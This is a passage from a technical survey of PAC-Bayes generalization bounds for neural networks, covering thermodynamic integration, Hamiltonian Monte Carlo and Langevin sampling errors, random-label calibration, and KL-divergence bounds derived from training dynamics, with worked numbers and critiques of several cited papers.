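Using the loss at the left end of each interval gives an estimated area under the curve of 1,000 × 0.5 + 2,000 × 0.25 + 6,000 × 0.125 = 1,750 nats. Using the right end gives 800 nats. Because the curve never rises, the true area lies between these values. The trapezium rule averages them, giving 1,275 nats.

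To get the KL divergence we subtract 9,000 × 0.05 = 450, which leaves 1,300 nats for the left-endpoint sum and 825 for the trapezium rule. The losses in this example come from the curve 500/(1,000 + β), so the exact KL divergence is 500 ln 10 − 450 = 701 nats. If the loss is the classification error and δ = 0.05, the bound on the true error is 0.251 with the left-endpoint sum, 0.199 with the trapezium rule and 0.183 with the exact area. Measuring at more temperatures would bring the first two bounds closer to the third.

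We can also use the same area in a bound for a single network w drawn from Q_β. Such a bound requires only the logarithm of the density ratio at w, which is −βL(w) − ln Z_β.

### Averaging over draws from the prior

Z_β is an average under the prior, and we can sample from the prior exactly. So the obvious estimate is Ẑ, the average of exp(−βL) over N random untrained networks. Its mean is Z_β, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds Z_β/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, therefore,

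−ln Z_β ≤ −ln Ẑ + ln(1/δ).

This is a rigorous upper bound for any N, and the guarantee adds only 3.7 nats at δ = 0.025. But the bound is usually far too high, because untrained networks almost never have a low loss. Suppose a fraction e⁻²⁰ of networks under the prior, or one in 485 million, has zero loss and the rest have a loss of 0.5. At β = 50, the true value of −ln Z_β is 20.0 nats, but the estimate stays at 25 nats until the sample contains a network with zero loss.

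More generally, networks typical of Q_β are about exp(KL) times as likely under Q_β as under P, so it takes roughly exp(KL) draws from the prior to find one. For the 701 nats in the example above, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ draws.

Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use such an average to certify controllers for simulated systems, including a pair of robots. Instead of Markov's inequality they apply McDiarmid's, which limits how far a function of many independent draws strays from its mean when no single draw matters much. For a loss between 0 and 1, their correction to −ln Ẑ is

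ln(1 + (e^β − 1)/N) × √(N ln(1/δ)/2).

They describe ln Ẑ as an unbiased estimate of ln Z_β, but only Ẑ is unbiased. On average, ln Ẑ is too low, so the upper limit remains valid.

Unlike the ln(1/δ) term from Markov's inequality, the correction vanishes as N grows, but N must be enormous before the correction is small. One of their experiments has only eight training sequences and δ = 0.2, for which their formula sets β to about 10. Even there, reducing the correction to 1 nat takes about 530 million draws, whereas the term from Markov's inequality is 1.6 nats for any number of draws.

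Learning the prior from part of the data reduces the KL divergence and therefore the number of draws we need. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues show that we can do this without changing the posterior. If we form a Gibbs posterior from the first m examples at inverse temperature βm/n, and then use it as the prior for the other n − m examples at β(n−m)/n, the two exponents add up to give the original Q_β. But we now have to draw from the first Gibbs posterior, which is again a sampling problem.

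### Errors in the temperature integral

Thermodynamic integration moves from the prior to the posterior in steps, so we don't have to search for rare networks. But we do have to sample from a Gibbs posterior at every temperature, which introduces several errors.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated KL divergence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Few temperatures | Too high with left endpoints | Add more temperatures |
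| Few sampled networks | Too high or too low | Confidence limits at each temperature |
| Correlated samples | Confidence limits too narrow | Thin the samples or estimate the correlation |
| Sampler off target at intermediate temperatures | Too high if the sampled losses are too high, otherwise possibly too low | A convergence guarantee, or a separate limit on −ln Z_β |
| Sampler off target at the final temperature | Too low | Add the KL divergence between the sampler's distribution and Q_β |

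Ujváry and colleagues use the trapezium rule to handle the first of these errors and state that it always overestimates the area. That requires the curve to be convex, meaning that it falls more and more slowly. Their proof of convexity is mistaken because one step multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. The curve's second derivative is the third central moment of the loss under Q_β, which is negative whenever the loss has a long tail towards low values.

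In the example where a share e⁻²⁰ of networks is perfect, the curve stays close to 0.5 until β is near 40 and then drops sharply. The true area under it between β = 0 and β = 50 is 20.0 nats, but the trapezium rule gives 12.6. The left-endpoint sum gives 25, which is safe because it overestimates the area. Whether the curve for a real network is convex is an empirical question, so a certificate should use left endpoints.

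The step from β = 0 to the lowest inverse temperature also matters. *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations* (Ujváry, 2023), the dissertation behind the paper, lists seven inverse temperatures for the full MNIST experiment, from 0.01n = 600 to n. If the calculation left out β = 0, it missed the area between 0 and 600. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a scaled loss of 0.25 in that experiment, so the missing area would be about 150 nats.

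Small errors in the measured losses add up over the range of β. If every mean loss is 0.001 too low and β = 60,000, the estimate of −ln Z_β is 60 nats too low. We therefore need an upper confidence limit at each temperature, with the total failure probability divided among the limits. The formula for the KL divergence subtracts the final loss, so we need a lower limit for that term. We can also drop the term, which makes the bound larger but keeps it valid.

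A Gaussian posterior G, trained as in the earlier sections, gives a separate check on the area. By the identity for arbitrary posteriors,

−ln Z_β ≤ β × (mean loss of G) + KL(G‖P).

Everything on the right is either exact or easy to estimate from independent draws. We can thus limit −ln Z_β rigorously without running a sampler on the Gibbs posterior at all. This doesn't help with the last row of the table. If the sampler's distribution is ν, then

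KL(ν‖P) = KL(ν‖Q_β) − β × (mean loss of ν) − ln Z_β,

and KL(ν‖Q_β) depends on the unknown density of ν. Leaving it out makes the KL divergence too small, just as leaving out the dependence between SGD-trained weights did.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks

Ujváry and colleagues wanted to know how much looser a bound becomes when the posterior has to be a Gaussian with independent weights. They sampled from the Gibbs posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weight vector as a particle rolling over a landscape whose height is βL(w) − ln P(w). The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps using the gradient, and accepts or rejects the end point. The accept-reject step corrects for errors in the simulated path, so the chain converges to the Gibbs posterior if it runs long enough.

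The networks had to be small. The one that distinguished odd from even digits had 15,742 weights and a single hidden layer of 20 units, and the one that classified all ten digits had 118,282 weights. For each temperature, Ujváry and colleagues ran four chains of 5,000 samples, and each sample took 50 to 750 gradient steps on the whole training set. According to Ujváry, one chain for the ten-digit network at the largest β took five hours and would have taken twelve with a more suitable step size. The prior was an independent Gaussian centred on random initial weights.

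They then accounted for the sampling error in three different ways:

- They thinned the chains to between 1,000 and 3,000 roughly uncorrelated samples and applied the binary kl inverse, as if the samples were independent.
- They used a confidence interval for Markov chains that is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and only under assumptions about the chain's bias and variance.
- They replaced KL(Q‖P) by n × (mean loss of G) + KL(G‖P), where G is the trained Gaussian. This holds for the sampler's distribution Q if KL(Q‖Q_β) is at most KL(G‖Q_β) + n × (mean loss of Q).

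The table gives the results for all 60,000 training images. The KL values are for the thinned samples, and the bounds are on the classification error at a stated confidence of 95%.

| Data and posterior | Training error | Test error | KL (nats) | Bound, thinned | Bound, asymptotic | Bound, through the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Gaussian | 0.096 | 0.093 | 630 | 0.164 | 0.145 | – |
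| Odd or even, Gibbs | 0.040 | 0.042 | 1,170 | 0.108 | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| Ten digits at 14×14 pixels, Gaussian | 0.139 | 0.131 | 840 | 0.238 | 0.199 | – |
| Ten digits at 14×14 pixels, Gibbs | 0.070 | 0.072 | 2,290 | 0.186 | 0.134 | 0.192 |
| Ten digits, Gaussian | 0.124 | 0.120 | 1,180 | 0.207 | 0.199 | – |
| Ten digits, Gibbs | 0.065 | 0.069 | 2,000 | 0.176 | 0.127 | 0.188 |

The Gibbs posterior is further from the prior than the Gaussian, but its training error is roughly half as large, and its bound is lower. Its bound also improves more with extra data. Going from 30,000 to 60,000 images lowered the thinned bound for ten digits from 0.225 to 0.176 for the Gibbs posterior and from 0.230 to 0.207 for the Gaussian. On the odd-or-even task, the Gaussian's bound did not improve.

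Much of the KL divergence in the table is an allowance for finite sampling. For the odd-or-even network, the asymptotic bound of 0.070 implies a divergence of about 460 nats, compared with 1,170 for the thinned samples. The binary kl inverse is loose here because it allows for losses that jump between 0 and 1, whereas networks drawn from the same Gibbs posterior have almost identical losses. A confidence limit that uses the measured variance would be tighter.

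The Gaussian check confirms that the allowance is too large. With half the data and 14×14 images, the thinned samples give a value of about 2,440 nats for −ln Z_β, but the Gaussian gives an upper limit of about 1,890. The asymptotic bound implies a value of roughly 1,850, which is consistent with that limit. Ujváry and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the KL divergence, because several of their bounds on the cross-entropy were higher for the Gibbs posterior than for the Gaussian, which cannot happen with exact values of the f_lambda bound.

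Another reason the bounds in the last column seem too low is that they match the formula only if the measured training error is used with no allowance for sampling. With the allowance from the thinned samples, they would be about 0.14 for odd or even and 0.22 for ten digits. The odd-or-even bound would still be below the Gaussian's 0.164. The ten-digit bound would be above the published 0.207, although that figure includes a much smaller sampling allowance.

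All the Gibbs bounds depend on how close the sampler is to its target. The four chains agreed in both weights and predictions, and nearly always contained the equivalent of at least 5,000 independent samples. These are good signs, but chains can also agree because they have all missed the same region. On the ten-digit task, the algorithm accepted fewer than 40% of the proposed moves at some temperatures, below the recommended 65%.

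The third treatment tolerates the most error. For the ten-digit network, it holds whenever the sampler's distribution is within about 1,400 nats of the Gibbs posterior, which seems a mild requirement. But nobody can verify even this from samples, for the same reason that repeated training runs cannot certify the KL divergence of SGD. Ujváry and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions cannot be fully checked, so their figures are best read as estimates of what a better posterior could achieve. These estimates are good evidence that independent Gaussian noise makes the bounds looser than necessary, at least for small networks.

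### Langevin sampling and its error terms

Maurer and colleagues use larger networks and a cheaper sampler. Langevin algorithms take an ordinary gradient step and add noise:

w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηw/(βσ²) + √(2η/β) ξ,

where η is the step size, σ the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior centred at zero, and ξ a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Most of their experiments estimate the gradient from small batches, which gives stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the method Dziugaite and Roy used for their private prior. Without an accept-reject step, the algorithm settles into a distribution that differs somewhat from Q_β, and the difference shrinks with η.

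Their Theorem 4.5 gives a PAC-Bayes bound for whatever distribution ν the sampler produces. In place of KL(ν‖P) it uses

(left-endpoint sum of sampled losses) − β × (mean loss of ν) + KL(ν‖Q_β) + Δ.

The first two terms are measurable. KL(ν‖Q_β) is the error at the final temperature, and Δ covers the errors at the intermediate ones. If the sampler overestimates the loss at every temperature, Δ is at most zero. This is plausible for chains that start at a high loss and work their way down, as all of theirs did. Otherwise, for a loss between 0 and 1,

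Δ ≤ sum over intervals of (length of interval) × √(KL(ν_k‖Q_k)/2),

where ν_k is the sampler's distribution at the left end of the interval and Q_k the Gibbs posterior there.

This second condition is very hard to meet. Maurer and colleagues use values of β up to 64,000 with 8,000 examples. If the sampler were within 0.01 nats of its target at every temperature, the limit on Δ would be about 4,500 nats, or more than half a nat per example. To lower that limit to 80 nats, the sampler would have to be within about 0.000003 nats of its target at every temperature.

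Theorems about Langevin algorithms bound KL(ν‖Q_β), but only for tiny steps. The bound that Maurer and colleagues use is roughly 8ηdβR²/α after a long run, where η is the step size, d is the number of weights, R limits the curvature of the loss and α measures how easily the process moves around the Gibbs posterior. This bound can distinguish the posterior at β from the one at 2β only if it is smaller than the divergence between them, which is at most β times the mean loss m(β). Their smallest network has 392,500 weights, so even if R, α and the mean loss were all 1, the step size would have to be below 1/(8 × 392,500), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. They used step sizes of 0.01 and 0.005, more than ten thousand times larger. Nobody can estimate R and α for such a network, and α shrinks as β grows.

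### Calibration on random labels

Because the rigorous error terms cannot be obtained in practice, Maurer and colleagues replace them with a correction factor. They run the same algorithm on the same images with random labels, where the true error in a two-class problem is known to be one half. Let A be the estimated KL divergence for the true labels and Ā the one for the random labels. They find the smallest factor r for which using rĀ as the KL divergence gives a bound of at least one half at every temperature. Then they use rA as the KL divergence for the true labels.

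This assumes that the sampler distorts both estimates by the same proportion. Maurer and colleagues support the assumption by sketching an argument for Bayesian linear regression. As β grows, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the labels stays constant, while the rest grows logarithmically and is the same for any labels. The assumption therefore holds in the limit, but only because both ratios tend to one. In that limit, true and random labels have nearly the same KL divergence, so the method could not be used to distinguish them. The argument gives little support for the assumption in the range of β where the bounds are useful.

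The correction may also be too small. The PAC-Bayes theorem implies that the KL divergence for random labels is large enough to allow an error of one half. At the temperature that determines r, rĀ is the smallest value that meets this requirement, so the actual divergence is probably at least as large. Maurer and colleagues state that this step requires the theorem to be tight. If it isn't, rA is too small, even if the proportionality assumption is correct.

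The table shows their results for two-class problems with 8,000 training examples and β = 64,000. The classes are low and high digits for MNIST, and animals and vehicles for CIFAR-10.

| Data and network | Factor r | Test error, Langevin | Calibrated bound | Test error, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.036 |
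| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.281 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.093 |

All the bounds are above the test error, and some are very close to it. But every calibration factor is below one, so the calibration always lowers the bound. For LeNet-5, it divides the estimated KL divergence by more than twelve. If the training error were zero, the bound without calibration would be about 0.37 instead of 0.038.

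A small factor can mean that a network fits random labels badly, as LeNet-5 did. The training error on random labels then stays closer to one half, so a small KL divergence is enough for the bound to reach one half. If a network could not fit random labels at all, r would be almost zero and the bound for the true labels would barely exceed the training error, whatever the actual KL divergence. The factors were stable over ten random seeds (0.75 ± 0.02 for the two-layer MNIST network), which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that it is correct.

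Maurer and colleagues also applied the method to all ten digits of MNIST. The calibrated bound was 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.2025 for a convolutional one with a test error of 0.018. They compare these bounds with the data-free certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which are 0.3155 and 0.2165 for the same architectures. Those certificates follow from a theorem with a stated failure probability, but no such theorem covers the calibrated bounds. Clerico and colleagues' certificate for the convolutional network, 0.1348, is lower than the calibrated bound. With ten classes, the error on random labels is 0.9 instead of one half, and Maurer and colleagues do not state which target they used. Using one half would make the factor too small.

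They present the calibration as a heuristic and the tightness of the bounds as a purely experimental finding. The calibration may well be useful for comparing models. On both data sets, the calibrated bound at β = 1,000 already ranked the three architectures in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000.

The last column of the table is their preliminary evidence about SGD itself. The Langevin algorithm becomes SGD when β goes to infinity and the noise disappears, so they suggest that bounds at very large β might carry over to SGD. In all six cases, SGD's test error was below the calibrated Langevin bound. This is encouraging, but it does not give a certificate for an SGD-trained network, because the bounds are heuristic and no theorem connects them to SGD. The KL divergence from a continuous prior also generally grows without limit as the noise disappears.

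## Bounding the KL divergence from the training dynamics

The Gibbs calculation depends on a sampler reaching its target distribution, and nobody can show this for a neural network. We can avoid the problem by starting from the initial weights. We know their distribution exactly, so we use it as the prior P and ask how far training can move the distribution of the weights away from P. There are versions of this approach for gradient descent without noise and with added Gaussian noise.

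### How a gradient step changes the density

Take a single weight w with loss L and step size η. One step moves it to w − ηL′(w). Two starting points a tiny distance ε apart end up (1 − ηh)ε apart, where h = L″(w) is the curvature. The same probability now fills an interval 1 − ηh times as wide, so the log density rises by

−ln(1 − ηh).

With curvature h = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1, each gradient step raises the log density by 0.105 nats. Where the curvature is negative, the step pushes points apart and the density falls.

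With d weights, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, takes the place of h. A small region around w changes its volume by a factor of det(I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, so the log density rises by

−ln det(I − ηH) = sum over i of −ln(1 − ηλᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. Adding up these changes along one training run gives the density of Q at the final weights, provided that no other starting point leads to the same place.

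### A bound for gradient descent

Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, put this density into the single-draw bound, which needs ln(Q/P) only at the weights drawn. Here the draw is the random initialisation, so the bound applies to the trained network itself, without noise in its weights. After K steps, with probability at least 1−δ over the data and the initialisation,

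kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [ln(P(w₀)/P(w_K)) − sum over steps of ln det(I − ηH) + ln(4√n/δ) + δ/2] / n.

The theorem requires a region of weight space in which the gradients at any two points differ by at most M times the distance between the points. The run must stay in this region with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and η must be at most 1/(2M). Under these conditions, a step can at most halve the distance between two points, so different starting points never lead to the same weights.

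If the initial weights are Gaussian with variance σ², the first term is (‖w_K‖² − ‖w₀‖²)/(2σ²). It is zero if the norm of the weights doesn't change, however far the weights move. For the digit classifier with 471,000 weights, a 10% increase in the sum of the squared weights adds about 24,000 nats, most of the budget of 31,000. For very wide networks trained with a squared loss and a step size inversely proportional to the width, Clerico and colleagues prove that this term grows at most in proportion to the width, although the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

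The second term is roughly η times the trace of H (the sum of its eigenvalues), added up over all steps. If the digit classifier takes 11,000 steps with η = 0.01 and its weights do not grow, the trace must average less than about 280 for the bound to stay below one half. One can estimate the trace without writing down H, because it equals the average of vᵀHv over vectors v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. Computing each vᵀHv takes about as much compute as a few gradients, but a certificate would also have to account for the error of this estimate.

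Clerico and colleagues work out one favourable case, in which training changes only the last layer and the loss is the cross-entropy. With the usual theoretical scaling, the trace is the average over images of

(mean squared feature) × (1 − sum of squared class probabilities).

For ten classes, the second factor is at most 0.9, and it falls towards zero as the predictions become confident. If the mean squared feature is 1, the 11,000 steps add at most about 100 nats. The trace might be much larger when all layers learn. This would have to be measured, and the paper has no experiments.

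The bound usually gets worse with longer training. Near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, each step concentrates Q further, and in the limit Q is supported on isolated points and its KL divergence is infinite. One therefore has to fix the number of steps in advance, or choose among K possible stopping times and add ln K to the numerator.

### Batches, momentum, kinks and large steps

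The argument extends to SGD if we condition on the batch order. For any order chosen without looking at the data, each step is still a fixed map, now with the Hessian of the batch loss. The bound then holds with probability at least 1−δ over the data, the initial weights and the order. Conditioning on the order increases the average KL divergence, relative to that of the full SGD distribution, by the mutual information between the order and the final weights, so the bound remains valid but is looser.

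The published formula for SGD has a sign error that can make the bound on the KL divergence too small. It contains I + ηH, but the paper's general theorem gives I − ηH. With h = 1 and η = 0.1, the printed formula subtracts 0.095 nats per step instead of adding 0.105.

Momentum, which most people use with SGD, is a more serious obstacle. We now have to track the joint density of the weights and their velocities, and each step raises the log density by d ln(1/μ), where μ is the momentum coefficient. For μ = 0.9 and 471,000 weights, that is about 49,600 nats per step. Weights and velocities that end up smaller than they started can offset some of this increase, but with Gaussian starting values the total offset is at most about one nat per weight, which is less than the increase from ten steps. The theorem also needs random initial velocities, but in practice they start at zero.

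ReLU networks break the smoothness condition because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. For example, the loss |w|, a sum of two ReLUs, has zero curvature everywhere except at the kink, so the formula gives no change in density. But each step moves every point a distance η towards zero, and points within η of zero then jump back and forth across it. If the initial density is flat, the density between −η and η doubles after one step and is 100 times its initial value after 99 steps. The formula leaves out this increase of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats in log density for a single weight.

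Large steps cause a similar problem. Where ηh passes through 1, the map folds back on itself, and starting points on either side of the fold can land on the same weights. The density computed along one run then omits the contribution of the other runs, so the computed KL divergence is too small. The theorem avoids folds by requiring ηh to be at most 1/2. Ordinary training does not stay within this limit. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent on the full training set typically drives the largest curvature up to about 2/η, four times what the theorem allows.

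Even for a smooth network trained with small steps, nobody can confirm from one run that a suitable region exists and that other runs would stay in it. The theorem is valid for an idealised form of training, but it has produced no numerical bounds so far.

### With added noise, the divergence has a ceiling

In Langevin dynamics, the added noise counteracts the squeezing. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky et al., 2025) uses this to bound the KL divergence at every moment of training, whether or not the process has converged.

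Suppose that a random training step leaves some distribution π unchanged. Take one population of networks with distribution Q_t and another with distribution π, and apply the same random step to both. Now compare the two joint distributions of "weights before, weights after". The probability of each move is the same in both populations and cancels from the density ratio, so the KL divergence between the joint distributions is still KL(Q_t‖π). If we then discard the weights before the step, the divergence can only stay the same or fall, because losing information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The second population still has distribution π, so

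KL(Q_{t+1}‖π) ≤ KL(Q_t‖π).

The information theorist Thomas Cover described this as a form of the second law of thermodynamics.

For Langevin dynamics with suitable weight decay, π is the Gibbs posterior Q_β, with the distribution of the initial weights as its prior. The identity from the previous section gives

KL(Q_t‖P) = KL(Q_t‖Q_β) − β × (mean loss at time t) − ln Z_β.

At the start Q₀ = P, so the left-hand side is zero and KL(P‖Q_β) = β × (initial loss) + ln Z_β. By the second law, KL(Q_t‖Q_β) is never larger than this. Substituting it cancels ln Z_β, the constant that was so hard to estimate, and leaves

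KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ β × (initial loss − mean loss at time t) ≤ β × (initial loss).

This bound does not depend on the number of weights, the training time or the shape of the loss. Earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics depended on gradient norms during training or grew exponentially with β. According to Harel and colleagues, one bound from 2020 contains a factor of exp(4βC), where C bounds the loss. For C = 1 and β = 1,000, this factor is e⁴⁰⁰⁰.

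The weight decay has to match the initial distribution. If the initial weights have half the variance that the decay implies, the mismatch adds 0.097 nats per weight, or about 45,000 nats for the digit classifier. The loss must also be twice continuously differentiable, and training must run in continuous time, because a discretised Langevin algorithm converges to a slightly different distribution with no known formula.

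With an accept-reject step, the argument also holds in discrete time. It then covers the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains of the previous section if they start from the prior, even if they never converge. For the ten-digit network with β = 60,000 and an initial scaled loss of about 0.25, the KL divergence is at most 15,000 nats. With the reported training error of 0.065, the bound would be about 0.37. That is about twice the published 0.176, but it doesn't require assuming that the chains have converged, which can't be verified. Estimating the mean training error would still require independent chains.

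### What the ceiling gives in numbers

Harel and colleagues print two versions of the bound on the gap between true and training error. For Langevin dynamics they give

gap ≤ √((β × initial loss + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

while their abstract and general theorem have n in place of 2n. The version with 2n is correct if one fixes an upper limit on the initial loss before seeing the data. Otherwise, ln(2√n/δ) should replace ln(1/δ), which adds about 6 nats for n = 55,000.

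In a two-class problem, an untrained network has a logistic loss of about ln 2 = 0.69. With n = 55,000 and β = 1,000, the KL divergence is at most 690 nats, and the gap is at most 0.08 with the 2n version or 0.11 with the looser one. At β = n, the KL divergence is at most about 38,000 nats, and the gap is at most 0.59 or 0.83. With the exact inverse of the binary kl and zero training error, the bound reaches 1 − exp(−0.69) = 0.50, the error of a coin toss, at β = n.

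The table gives results for a fully connected network with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST with the digits grouped into two classes. The second-to-last column is the training error plus the published gap, and the last column is the result of applying the exact inverse to the same KL limits.

| β/n | Training error | Test error | Training error plus gap | Exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
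| 0.03 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.283 | 0.215 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.409 | 0.329 |
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.525 | 0.453 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.862 | 0.781 |
| No noise | 0.000 | 0.023 | above 1 | – |

The lowest bound comes with the highest noise and the worst test error. On photographs of house numbers, the lowest sum of training error and gap was 0.134, with a test error of 0.103. None of these figures is a certificate, because the theorem does not cover the ReLU networks or the discretised algorithm used in the experiments.

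The gap limit is the same for true and random labels, because an untrained network's loss hardly depends on the labels. This made the partition bound wrong, but the theorem still holds because the noise prevents memorisation. On random labels the true error is one half, so at β = 1,000 and n = 55,000 the average training error must stay above about 0.42. Real networks memorise random labels at much larger β, where the theorem no longer gives a useful limit. The theorem can therefore guarantee that a very noisy network generalises, but it can't explain why a less noisy one generalises on true labels and not on random ones.

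A bound that holds for a single run, rather than on average over runs, uses the largest possible initial loss instead of the mean initial loss, so one would have to cap the logistic loss, which is otherwise unbounded.

### Using convergence to lower the ceiling

Maurer and colleagues bring the labels back in through their Proposition 4.2. Let λ_t be the share of the initial divergence from the Gibbs posterior that remains at time t, so that λ_t = KL(Q_t‖Q_β)/KL(P‖Q_β). Putting this into the same identity gives

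KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ λ_t × β × (initial loss) + (1 − λ_t) × (area under the loss curve from 0 to β).

The area is −ln Z_β from the previous section, and it depends on the labels. At the start, λ_t = 1 and the bound equals the ceiling of Harel and colleagues. As the process converges, the bound moves towards the area. In the earlier example with a loss of 500/(1,000 + β) and β = 9,000, the ceiling is 4,500 nats and the area is 1,151 nats. When a tenth of the initial divergence remains, the bound is about 1,490 nats.

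The bound stays valid if λ_t is replaced by any upper limit on it, but no useful limit below 1 is known for neural networks. If the Gibbs posterior satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant α, then λ_t is at most exp(−2αt/β). With α = 1 and β = 9,000, this limit falls to 0.1 after a training time of about 10,400, or about a million steps of size 0.01. The real α could be far smaller. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues note in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) that α typically shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls.

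### Noise that exists only in the proof

The Langevin results require Gaussian noise that ordinary SGD does not have. In 2021, Gergely Neu and three co-authors left SGD unchanged and added the noise only in their proof, which defines a copy of the SGD weights with Gaussian noise added at every step. The noise spreads out the copy's distribution, so the mutual information between its weights and the training set can be finite. The proof bounds the generalization gap for the copy and then transfers the result to the real weights.

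Clerico and colleagues summarise the bound as having two terms. One depends on how sensitive the gradients along the path are to changes in the weights and the data, and the other on how much the noise changes the loss at the end. If the data shift one step by ηg, where g is the part of the gradient that depends on the particular examples, and the noise has standard deviation s, the Gaussian KL formula shows that the step adds about η²‖g‖²/(2s²) nats to the KL divergence. More noise therefore reduces the first term but increases the second.

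A rough calculation suggests that the bound will rarely be useful for large networks. The total noise has to stay below 0.01 per weight, the standard deviation that badly damaged a ResNet-18 in an earlier example. Spreading that noise evenly over 10,000 steps limits s to 0.0001 per step. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step then adds 500,000 × ‖g‖² nats. The total would stay at 25,000 nats, or half a nat per training image, only if ‖g‖ were about 0.002. It seems likely to be far larger than that for most of training, although spreading the noise unevenly could help somewhat.

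A low value would not be a risk certificate either, because the bound holds on average over training sets, with no stated probability for the one used. Its terms are also averages over training sets, which one usually has to approximate. Clerico and colleagues point out that the bound improves more slowly with n than their own, though it depends less strongly on the step size.

### How much noise ordinary SGD has

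SGD gets its noise from the batches, and the stationary-Gaussian model converts this noise into a temperature. Near a minimum with curvature h, SGD settles into a variance of about ηv/(2h), where v is the variance of the batch gradient for that weight. Langevin dynamics settles into 1/(βh). The two agree when

β = 2/(ηv).

If η = 0.01 and the gradient noise of the digit classifier has a total norm of 1, spread evenly over its 471,000 weights, then β is 94 million, about 1,700 times n, and the upper bound on the KL divergence is 65 million nats. The norm would have to be about 41 to bring β down to n. The value of 1 is an assumption, but even a norm of 10 would leave β at 17 times n, and the noise shrinks as the network fits its training data.

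The theorem also requires an unusually large weight decay. With an initial standard deviation of 0.04, the coefficient must be 0.011 at β = n and 0.63 at β = 1,000, whereas people often use about 0.0005.

Even the right amount of noise would not be enough, because SGD's noise varies by direction. Harel and colleagues note that in overparameterised networks the noise may be confined to a few directions, so that the weights concentrate on a low-dimensional surface and the KL divergence becomes infinite.

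One could add isotropic noise on purpose, but the network must still learn despite it. Tsipory and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks with smooth activations reach a low training loss under Langevin dynamics, down to a floor of at least order n/(βλ₁), where λ₁ measures how distinct the training inputs are and cannot exceed a constant. A low floor therefore requires β well above n, while a useful bound on the generalization gap requires β below n. No β satisfies both, at least up to unspecified constants. The MNIST experiments were more encouraging, with a training error below 3% at β = 0.4n.
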